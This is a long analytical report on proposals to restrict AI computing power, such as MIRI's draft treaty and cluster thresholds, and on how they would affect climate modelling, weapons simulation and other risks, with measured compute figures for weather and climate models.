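# Restricting Computing Power to Reduce AI Risk: The Trade-offs with Climate Change, Nuclear Weapons and Other Existential Risks

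## What restricting computing power means and which other risks it could touch

Restrictions on computing power are rules that limit how much calculation anyone may use to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or how many of the necessary chips anyone may hold without supervision. Their advocates mostly want to reduce existential risk, which is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They fear that developers will build a system far more capable than people and lose control of it, and they regard the chip supply as the most practical place to intervene. Milder rules already exist, such as export controls on chips and requirements to report very large AI projects, but the harsher ones have only been drafted.

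Scientists also need big computers to project the climate, nuclear laboratories to check ageing warheads without detonating them, and biologists to study pandemics. So a limit on computing power that lowers one risk could raise another, which policy analysts call a risk-risk trade-off.

### Units, chips and training runs

Researchers in the field call computing power *compute*. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. The two are easy to mix up, and rules use both. Limits on an AI project apply to the total number of FLOP it uses, while limits on a data centre apply to how many it can perform per second.

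A training run is the computation that uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but popular models answer questions constantly, so most AI computing goes to inference. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite Amazon's estimate that inference accounts for 90 per cent of the AI computing in its own cloud.

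The usual benchmark for hardware is the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with the same capacity. Physical simulation often needs 64 bits per number, while AI training needs only 16 or fewer, so a chip's 16-bit speed is a poor guide to how well it will run a climate model.

Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Sastry and colleagues assume that they reach 30 per cent of their rated speed, which gives, for 1,000 H100s over 30 days:

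1,000 chips × 720 hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.30 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use. Training it would take the same 1,000 chips a little over two years. Developers buy chips by the thousand to shorten that time, and 10,000 chips would finish in about eleven weeks.

### Why the chips are the point of control

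AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and once it is public nobody can recall it. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties: outsiders can detect large groups of chips, owners can exclude people from using them, anyone can count them, and very few firms make them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

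Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways a government can use computing power to govern AI. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building what, for instance through a registry of chips or reports from cloud companies. The second is allocation, which means directing chips toward some users and away from others. The third is enforcement, which means making sure rules are followed. The ideas for enforcement are speculative, and include chips that can't be linked into large clusters, chips that stop working when a licence expires, and training runs that start only after several parties have approved them cryptographically. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

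Allocating computing power can mean giving some uses more of it as well as giving others less. Sastry and colleagues mention directing compute to climate and public health work, as does the course provider BlueDot Impact. A government that withheld chips from AI developers could, in principle, give them to climate modellers, so the trade-off depends partly on what happens to the withheld chips.

### Four kinds of restriction

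A reporting threshold requires developers to tell the authorities about any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. BlueDot Impact describes the two best-known examples. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models from 10^25 FLOP of training, and an American executive order of 2023, since repealed, set its threshold at 10^26. Such a rule doesn't take computing power away from anyone, so it adds paperwork for scientists at most.

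A cap on training runs bans any run that uses more than a set amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants a long international halt. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sketches a "pause button" with the same purpose, which would work through supply-chain controls, licences or limits in the hardware. Such a cap would not forbid weather simulations, because they are not training runs. But somebody would have to check that a machine supposedly simulating weather is not training a model, so enforcement would also involve users with no interest in AI.

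Limits on unsupervised clusters follow from that need to check. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The rule would apply however the owner used the chips, so it would cover an oceanography group with a rack of 20 H100s as well as an AI start-up. The group could keep its computing but would have to move the rack to a monitored site and accept inspection there.

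The broadest restrictions limit chip production or research. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include production caps. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual quota on AI chips but acknowledge that it would raise prices for everyone, most hurt those who already struggle to pay, and discourage investment in factories that take years to build. A milder version is a "compute reserve", in which a government buys the chips and releases them slowly. Sastry and colleagues note that the government could lend out the chips for non-AI work in the meantime, which would reduce the harm to science.

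Limits on research are meant to stop better algorithms from weakening a cap on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. (BlueDot Impact gives a similar figure, a halving every eight months.) At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to hold capability where it was. By the conversion above, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in ten days. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, but exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They hope the harm outside AI will be negligible.

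If the research limits failed, the cap would have to be low enough to affect ordinary work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute that various harmful campaigns with small AI models would require with the compute used by typical academic and business AI jobs. The two ranges overlap heavily. The compute for a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt a great deal of legitimate work. The comparison covers only AI jobs, not physical simulation.

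### Five routes to other risks

When people consider how limits on computing power could affect other risks, they think first of lost simulations. Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, says in an interview *on the compute governance era and what has to come after* that the chips inside tanks and rockets are closer to those in a washing machine than to AI chips. But missile trajectories are calculated on supercomputers, where he says "maybe the chips are closer". The effect of restrictions on simulation depends largely on how close they are. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude non-AI compute entirely, and they estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. That is reassuring about phones and laptops, but less so about supercomputers, whose owners may buy the same kinds of chips as AI developers. Limits built into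 the hardware are a particular worry, because a chip that cannot communicate at full speed with thousands of others would slow any large job that needs such communication.

A restriction could also deprive the world of specialised AI models, which do one thing, such as predicting the shape of a protein. These tend to be small. The protein model AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so a ceiling on the largest runs would not affect a model of that size, though a lower one might. Small biological models might also help somebody design a pathogen, and the repealed American order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for others. A restriction that covered such models could therefore remove tools for starting a pandemic as well as tools for fighting one.

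Restricting computing power could also delay advanced AI that might help to prevent wars, pandemics or runaway warming, and those dangers continue while the world waits. Philosophers call risks that accumulate over time state risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, and the same for climate change together with other environmental damage. At those rates, each year of delay adds about 0.002 percentage points of risk from the two combined. The essay also estimates that each year of delay lowers AI risk by about 1 per cent. Even if that means 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, rather than a full percentage point, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points, about fifty times the added risk.

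Delay is clearly better on these numbers, but that result depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent figure, which cannot be measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows why the figure could be smaller or zero. In its model of an AI company, capability research and safety research use the same chips. The stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, so the company reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Waiting lowers the danger in some ways and raises it in others, and whether a pause helps in the model depends on which effects are larger.

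Restricting computing power could mean losing some simulations, but it could also lower emissions, because data centres consume a lot of power. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) lists AI's energy use among the ways AI could worsen climate change, along with misinformation and the use of AI to find oil and gas. However, a cap on training alone might save little energy if most AI computing is inference.

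The remaining route is conflict over enforcement, the only one through which a compute limit could directly affect the risk of nuclear war. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that pursued superintelligence, but they allow for escalation to other means of disrupting the project. In a footnote, they compare the danger of creating one such system to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that believed this might accept considerable risks to stop a rival.

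### Which catastrophes count

Climate change and nuclear war are often called global catastrophes rather than existential risks. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but survivors might rebuild. Scher and colleagues rely on this distinction when they write that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted war or terrorism, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible.

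The choice of which harms to count can decide the comparison before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose that a compute limit made a nuclear war slightly more likely, and that such a war would kill a billion people without ending civilisation. Someone who counts only existential risk would give this almost no weight, so almost any reduction in AI risk would outweigh it, whereas it would matter enormously to someone who counts expected deaths this century. The 1-in-1,000 figures above cover only existential risk. The chance of a catastrophic nuclear war must be higher, since it also includes wars that people survive. An intermediate position treats a catastrophe that people survive as a contributor to existential risk, because it may leave them poorer, more hostile and worse at handling the next danger.

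Little published work treats this trade-off directly. The 2022 essay on timelines comes closest, but it weighs the delay of advanced AI and not the loss of computing for other purposes. Scher and colleagues list the downsides of their treaty as forgone AI benefits, some danger of authoritarianism, the loss of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information, and harm to industry and markets. The list does not include harm to climate models or weapons simulations. Koopmanschap and Barten address only technical feasibility. The evidence therefore has to come from treaty drafts, measurements of how much computing power climate and weapons codes need, and the record of earlier controls on supercomputers, and most of it was produced to answer other questions.

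## What the proposed limits would cover, read clause by clause

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has fifteen articles, most with commentary, so a reader can work out in some detail what would happen to a computer that runs climate or weapons simulations. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, and its main terms have not changed since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) and the shorter version that Scher and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026 have the same thresholds. An earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and comparing the two drafts shows where the drafters changed their minds.

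Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would track chips, inspect facilities and review training runs, and either Council member could veto the CTB's decisions. If the CTB's director-general saw a security risk, the director-general could change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the Council would have to agree to the change. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, so a scientist planning a ten-year project could not count on them staying the same.

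### Training runs

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones face no requirements. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

The limits in Article IV apply to training runs, so a physical simulation of the climate or of an ageing warhead would not count towards them even if it used 10^26 operations. The only scientific projects the training ban would prevent are those that train large AI models, such as neural networks that learn to forecast weather from past observations. Scientists could keep using existing language models but would not get better ones.

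Article II defines AI as any system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning" or action in the world, a definition that Scher and colleagues admit may be too broad. Some climate models are borderline cases because they combine physical equations with a neural network that approximates a process such as cloud formation. On a natural reading, training the network would count toward the threshold, but running the finished model would not.

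A group that wanted to train a model in the middle band would have to submit its code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give CTB staff supervised access to its data. According to MIRI, American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve. The group could use only techniques on a list that the CTB maintains, which would constrain research because the main purpose of a project is often to develop a new technique. The CTB could also pause the run if it objected to anything it saw.

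Article IV of the draft requires approval for runs in this band, but the commentary describes only reporting. The commentary was probably left over from the earlier draft, in which developers had to report such runs in advance and thirty days without a reply counted as approval, although the agency could extend that period. The difference matters to a research group when the agency is slow, because the project would usually go ahead under the old rule but would have to wait under the new one.

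Article IV.4 would loosen the limits somewhat by allowing the CTB to authorise specialised training. The earlier draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, along with anything else the director-general considers safe. A carve-out could permit a run above 10^24 FLOP or give smaller runs a presumption of approval. Under the earlier draft, it would have needed a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council. The newer draft gives the decision to the CTB, which should be faster, but leaves each of the two superpowers with a veto. The examples do not include climate or weather. Developers of a large climate network would have to ask for a carve-out, though they would have a good case.

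### Why every supercomputer counts

The rules on clusters cover much more than the rules on training. In Article II, a "covered chip cluster" is any cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. The list of examples includes "every supercomputer".

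The breadth is deliberate. Scher and colleagues see no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they propose to monitor any cluster above the limit whose chips could train or run AI. Their measure of capacity also multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operation, which makes a 64-bit operation count for four times as much as a 16-bit one. A machine built for high-precision physics would cross the line at:

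16 chips × 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s × (16 ÷ 64) ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 64 bits

MIRI describes 16 H100s as roughly the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, so the rule would cover many academic groups as well as national computing centres.

Article V gives each country 120 days to find its covered clusters and consolidate them into declared facilities. For science, the main loss would probably be the weeks or months when a cluster was being moved. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners if they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters who had to move their chips could keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way, and many climate scientists also use remote machines.

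That period could be longer, however. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but that moving the chips might take longer because the receiving facilities could need more space and power. They mention a staged alternative that would start with sites holding more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then move to those with more than 10,000, and so on down. This would suit university groups, which would come last, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

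After the move, a computing centre's country would have to update a register of the centre's chips and their connections every 90 days. Any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the CTB had certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from it without permission. Under Article V, countries should also avoid housing AI chips alongside other computer hardware, which is difficult for supercomputers that combine both in a single machine. According to the commentary, however, this separation is not strictly necessary and may not be worth the trouble.

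Inspection is a bigger problem for a weapons laboratory than for a weather service. Article VII.5 lets the CTB vary its checks by how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. At a sensitive site, automated monitoring might replace some visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues have in mind intelligence agencies and militaries whose computers "have nothing to do with AI" but exceed the limit. Such sites would still have to show that they were not training prohibited models, and other countries might resent the special treatment.

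This clause fits nuclear laboratories well. A climate centre has no military secrets to protect, so it could ask for lighter checks only by arguing that it was unlikely to train AI, and that argument gets weaker as climate scientists start using neural networks.

### Clauses that could stop or slow a simulation

For people outside AI, Article VII.3 is the most serious clause in the draft. If the CTB decided that it could not be sure a machine was free of prohibited work, the operator would have to turn it off, even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Inspectors would then keep checking that it stayed off. Article VII has no exception for weather forecasting or any other essential service.

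How often this would happen depends on whether inspectors can tell a simulation from a training run. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues expect to need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better technology matures. They cite an estimate that chip security able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. National supercomputing centres would probably keep running in the meantime, because there are few enough to station inspectors at them. University clusters seem more likely to be shut down, since there are many of them and few qualified inspectors.

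*Article VII*, the earlier draft on the book's website, included on-chip mechanisms among the possible methods of verification. The November 2025 version adds "remote deactivation", which would allow the Executive Council to disable chips if nobody could verify compliance. The Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China would have to agree before it disabled a third country's chips, which gives that country some protection but perhaps not much reassurance.

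Under Article VII.4 the CTB could leave a machine on but restrict how it works. The draft lists three sorts of restriction, and their effects on simulation would be quite different:

- Limits on communication between chips are meant to permit inference while preventing training, which requires much more of it. A climate model could suffer too, because it divides the atmosphere into cells and spreads them over many chips, and neighbouring cells have to exchange results at every time step.
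- Limits on a chip's speed or memory bandwidth would slow nearly everything that runs on it.
- Limits on numerical precision might do simulation no harm at all. A chip that could perform only 64-bit arithmetic would be a poor tool for training AI and a perfectly good one for most physics. The stated aim is to separate AI from other workloads, which fits this reading, but the draft does not specify which precisions to restrict.

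All three are optional. A careful CTB could use precision limits at simulation centres and reserve the communication limits for data centres that run chatbots. But Article VII does not require this, and the CTB's inspectors would answer to a Council whose purpose is to prevent superintelligence. When in doubt, they would have reason to choose the stricter limit.

### Fewer chips and older designs

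The clauses so far concern existing machines, but two others affect the supply of new ones. Article VI.7 lets the Executive Council cap annual world production of AI chips at a level that would replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". Article VI.2 halts production at any factory that the CTB cannot monitor. AI chips last only a few years, so a simulation centre that could not replace them would soon lose computing power. Its access to replacements would depend partly on whether climate research counted as an approved application, a term that Article VI does not define.

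Scher and colleagues considered ending AI chip production entirely but decided against it because the world would lose the chips' benefits. They want production to continue under supervision. A cap under Article VI.7 would be a precaution against a country stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

The limits on research would probably hold back simulation more in the long run. Article VIII.1 restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Formally, the CTB would decide whether to ban each kind of restricted research or only supervise it, but the commentary describes a ban. The reasoning is that a data centre with more efficient chips needs less electricity and is easier to hide. But climate and weapons laboratories buy many of the same chips. Some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so halting manufacturing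 improvements could hold back ordinary processors too.

This loss depends on how long the agreement lasts, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades. For example, if chips would otherwise double in speed every three years, then after fifteen years of frozen designs, a centre with a fixed number of chips would have 1/32 of the speed it could have had. It could make up some of the difference by buying more chips, if the production cap allowed it and the centre could afford the electricity. The cost of moving clusters into monitored facilities, by contrast, comes mostly in the first year.

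Article VIII.2 protects climate science more directly than any other clause. It permits and encourages AI research on specific applications and names climate modelling, drug discovery and materials science among them. The earlier version of *Article VIII*, on the book's website, had no such clause and restricted any research into forms of AI other than machine learning, whatever the purpose.

However, the protection covers only the subject of the research. A group could develop and publish a better climate network, but it would still have to keep its chips in a monitored facility and turn them off if verification failed. An engineer designing a faster AI chip for climate models would face the same restrictions under Article VIII.1 as anyone else. No clause in Articles V to VII exempts scientific simulation as such.

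Countries outside the agreement would face the strictest limits. They could expect to be refused AI chips, and they would need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, a category that includes most modern processors. They could still rent computing power from member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this if necessary.

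A country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable all its covered clusters before leaving. The drafters want to keep former members from racing to superintelligence, and they describe what the country would lose as "AI infrastructure". But the definition of a covered cluster includes every supercomputer, so on a literal reading the country would also lose the machines that forecast its weather. Adding one sentence to let departing countries continue supervised weather and climate computing would prevent most of this harm.

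### How other proposals compare

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Later proposals vary widely in how much computing they would leave unrestricted.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the strictest limit, a ban on owning more than about eight H100s without monitoring, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on their book's website. They accept that a few people will struggle with interesting projects if the limit is too low, but argue that everyone will die if it is too high. The annotated draft doubles the number to 16, with a note that this is probably still safe for some time.

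The argument for a low limit depends on how well it accounts for the harm the limit would do. If the limit only frustrated a few enthusiasts, caution would clearly be right, but if it also slowed work on pandemics or nuclear safety, lives would be at stake either way. Someone who shares the authors' view of superintelligence would still choose the low limit, because they think no other danger is nearly as serious. A reader who puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent would want to know how much harm the limit would do before agreeing to it.

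Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) also calls for hard limits on computing power, but its strictest checks start with much larger machines. They would apply to clusters with fast internal connections that can perform 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit operations. Such a cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data about the cluster's activity and requests for more computation. Nearly all university clusters would fall below this threshold, but the largest scientific machines would not, and a forecasting centre would depend on permission arriving on time.

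| Proposal | Threshold | What the threshold triggers | Allowance for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP per training run; 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | Ban on the run; monitored facility for the cluster | Carve-outs for specialised training; lighter checks at sensitive sites; climate modelling among permitted AI research |
| Earlier draft (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Same | Same, but runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP need only a report | Carve-outs by two-thirds vote; no clause on climate research |
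| Yudkowsky and Soares (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | About 8 H100s | Ban on unmonitored ownership | Larger clusters permitted if monitored |
| Aguirre (Keep the Future Human) | 10^18 FLOP/s per cluster | Regular permission from a remote governor | Operators can request more computation |

The cluster thresholds in the table differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and none of them distinguishes scientific computing from AI. A higher threshold protects small research groups, but a national weather service's computer is likely to exceed any limit low enough to constrain an AI company, so the exemptions matter more to the service than the threshold does.

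Who a limit affects also depends on how it is enforced. If Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" were a licence for training runs, it would not affect a weather service, but a limit built into a chip would apply wherever the chip was used.

### Laws in force

The best-known AI laws that use compute thresholds set no comparable ceiling. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer who passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers who pass 10^26 FLOP to publish information about safety and report critical incidents. Both laws allow developers to train models ten or a hundred times larger than these thresholds. MIRI's ban would begin at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

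These laws apply to developers of AI models, so neither imposes duties on someone running a physical simulation, however large the computer. Neither limits how many chips a laboratory may own. Export controls do withhold computing power. Scher and colleagues point out that American controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them have covered dozens of countries in recent years. Such controls restrict foreign buyers, including scientific ones, but laboratories in the exporting country can still buy as many chips as they can afford.

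## Measured computing needs of weather and climate models

How much a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would hinder climate science depends on how finely its models divide up the planet. A global model with grid squares 40 km wide could run on about ten modern AI chips, while one with squares 1.25 km wide has used 20,480. Coarse models, which have produced most climate projections, could therefore stay below the limit, but models that simulate individual storms across the globe would exceed it.

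### Why finer grids cost so much

A physical climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into layers of cells. Each cell holds a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind speed. The computer uses the laws of physics to calculate how those numbers will change over the next few seconds or minutes, given the conditions in the cell and its neighbours. It then updates every cell and repeats the process until it has simulated a day, a year or a century.

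The time steps have to be short. If air or a pressure wave could cross several cells in one step, the calculation would become unstable and produce nonsense. Halving the width of the squares makes four times as many of them and also halves the longest safe step, so the computer has eight times as much work to do. With a fixed number of layers:

work per simulated day ∝ 1 ÷ (grid spacing)^3

Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, ran the ICON model on 10 km and 1.25 km grids. The finer grid has 64 times as many cells, and the atmosphere's time step falls from 75 seconds to 10. Together these changes multiply the work by 480, close to the 512 given by the cube rule.

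Scientists use this much computing power mainly to simulate thunderstorms. On a 100 km grid, a whole storm fits inside one square, so the model can only estimate its average effect with a formula. These formulas are a major source of uncertainty in climate projections, according to *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026). On grids finer than about 5 km, the model can simulate the larger storms directly from the equations of physics.

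### The ICON run

Klocke and colleagues simulated the atmosphere, ocean, land, vegetation and carbon cycle together at 1.25 km, which they believe nobody had done before. They used 20,480 GH200 "superchips", about 85 per cent of the German supercomputer JUPITER. Each superchip joins an ordinary processor to a graphics processor (GPU) of the same generation as the H100. The model simulated 145.7 days per day of computing. The work won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *ICON team receives international recognition for groundbreaking achievements in high-performance computing*.

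Climate scientists often want about thirty simulated years, enough to separate a trend from ordinary variation. If each superchip counts as one H100, such a run would need:

30 × 365 days ÷ 145.7 ≈ 75 days of computing

20,480 chips ÷ 16 = 1,280 times the limit

A small group limited to sixteen GH200 GPUs could not run the model even if it were willing to wait longer, because the model would not fit in the chips' memory. Storing the state of the simulated Earth alone takes about 8 terabytes, and the sixteen GPUs have 1.5 terabytes in total. In practice, the model needed at least 2,048 chips to fit in memory, which is 128 times the limit. Simulating thirty years on that many chips would take about eleven months.

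Klocke and colleagues measured this speed over only three simulated hours, excluding start-up time and saving no results until the end. They expect these omissions to matter little in a long run, because start-up happens once and the computer can save results while it calculates. But hardware failures and queues delay long runs, so 75 days is probably optimistic.

ICON performs few calculations on each number it fetches, so its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data in and out of memory. Of the restrictions that MIRI's draft treaty would let inspectors impose, a moderate limit on how fast chips do arithmetic might hardly affect ICON, but halving their memory bandwidth would nearly halve its speed. Limits on communication could also slow the model, because its ocean part has to solve one set of equations across the whole globe at every step, which requires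 constant exchanges between processors. Klocke and colleagues warn that this could become the bottleneck on even larger machines. JUPITER gives each superchip a 200-gigabit-per-second connection, eight times the speed at which the treaty would start to treat linked chips as one cluster.

### Which models fit under the limit

Much coarser models need far less computing power. Klocke and colleagues ran a 10 km version of ICON, without ocean biology and chemistry, on 160 superchips and simulated 798 days per day. A 40 km version would have a sixteenth as many horizontal grid cells and could take time steps four times as long. They estimate that it could make good use of 2.5 nodes (ten superchips) and simulate about 3,190 days per day. At that rate, a century would take eleven or twelve days. Adding more chips would hardly help, because each would have too few cells to use its full capacity.

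This is an extrapolation, and a real 40 km model would need extra formulas for the storms it could not resolve. Still, 40 km is finer than the roughly 100 km grids typical of global climate projections. The same kind of coarse model can estimate how much the Earth would cool after a nuclear war. Energy figures also suggest that conventional models need relatively little computing power. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 89 kilowatt-hours per simulated year for thirteen recent models. If each superchip drew JUPITER's limit of 680 watts, the 1.25 km version of ICON would use about 840,000 kilowatt-hours per simulated year.

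Sixteen chips probably have enough memory for a global model only if its grid spacing is somewhat above 10 km. The 1.25 km model needed at least 2,048 chips, and a 10 km grid has 1/64 as many squares, which suggests a minimum of 32 chips. Sixteen could then hold a grid of about 14 km. Better use of memory could allow a finer grid, but not one as fine as 1 km.

A centre that runs only coarse models could still exceed the limit by running many simulations at once. Climate scientists repeat simulations with slightly different starting conditions, and with different emissions assumptions and versions of the physics. Fifty simulations on ten chips each would take 500 chips if they ran at the same time, far above the limit. The centre would have to move to a monitored facility or run the simulations one after another.

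Weather and climate models can run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, but Klocke and colleagues found that this took about four times as much energy for the same 10 km simulation. Even very fine-scale models can run this way. *DestinE's Climate Change Adaptation Digital Twin shortlisted for the ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, 2025) describes tests of a 1 km model on up to 6,000 nodes of ordinary processors in Spain. A treaty that restricted only AI chips would still allow the use of ordinary processors, but the MIRI draft covers every supercomputer.

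### Other fine-scale models

Kilometre-scale models are already used for more than short demonstrations. Destination Earth, a European Union project to build a digital copy of the planet, has projected the climate to 2040 on a grid of about 5 km. According to ECMWF, the projection ran at about 0.6 simulated years per day and produced about 7 petabytes of output. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) describes a 124-year simulation of the atmosphere at 2.6 km, made to help France and its overseas territories plan for climate change.

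The American model SCREAM won the climate version of the Gordon Bell Prize in 2023. It covers only the atmosphere and land, on a 3.25 km grid. Klocke and colleagues give its speed as 458 simulated days per day, while *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* gives 419.5. *SD3* (2026) reports that a more recent rival to ICON ran at 205.7 simulated days per day on a 1.5 km grid, using a Chinese machine. The cube rule would reduce that to about 119 on ICON's finer grid. *SD3* also stresses sustained running over peak speed, and contrasts ICON's three-hour test with a SCREAM experiment that lasted 40 simulated days.

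| Model | Grid spacing | Chips | Simulated days per day | Time for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON, full Earth system (Klocke and colleagues) | 1.25 km | 20,480 GH200 | 145.7 | 75 days |
| ICON, same model on fewer chips (Klocke and colleagues) | 1.25 km | 2,048 GH200 | 32.7 | 335 days |
| SD3 (*SD3*) | 1.5 km | 24,576 GPUs | 205.7 | 53 days |
| SCREAM, atmosphere and land (Klocke and colleagues) | 3.25 km | 32,768 AMD GPUs | 458 | 24 days |
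| ICON, atmosphere and ocean (Klocke and colleagues) | 10 km | 160 GH200 | 798 | 14 days |
| ICON, estimate only (Klocke and colleagues) | 40 km | 10 GH200 | 3,192 | 3 to 4 days |

### Forecasters that learn from past weather

Some weather models replace most of the physics with a neural network trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Most are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts its state six or twelve hours later. To forecast two weeks ahead, it uses each prediction as the input for the next.

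These large steps make the method very fast. A 15-day forecast takes 30 steps of twelve hours, whereas the 10 km version of ICON would take 17,280 steps of 75 seconds. In many cases the network also uses a much coarser grid.

Early networks gave a single forecast and learned to minimise its average error. This made forecasts blurry, since the safest guess about a storm that might go north or south is a weak storm in between. Newer systems produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that should cover the range of likely outcomes. Many developers train and test them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

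CRPS = average of |x_i − y| − ½ × average of |x_i − x_j|

Here x_i and x_j are two forecasts from the ensemble, y is what happened, and a lower score is better. The first term measures how far the forecasts were from what happened. The second lowers the score as the forecasts spread out, so a system gets the best score on average when its spread matches the real uncertainty.

In *U-Cast*, Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) trained a fairly standard image-processing network for 100 passes through the data to make single forecasts, and then for eight passes to produce ensembles. The forecasts in an ensemble differ because of dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal connections each time. U-Cast had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physical ensemble for 92.9 per cent of the combinations of weather variable and forecast length, by 5 per cent on average.

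Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, used a similar approach with much smaller networks, which beat the physical ensemble on 96 per cent of 570 targets. The average improvement on the main targets was 8.3 per cent. This result is harder to check than U-Cast's because the paper is a single-author preprint and Cheon plans to release the code only on publication.

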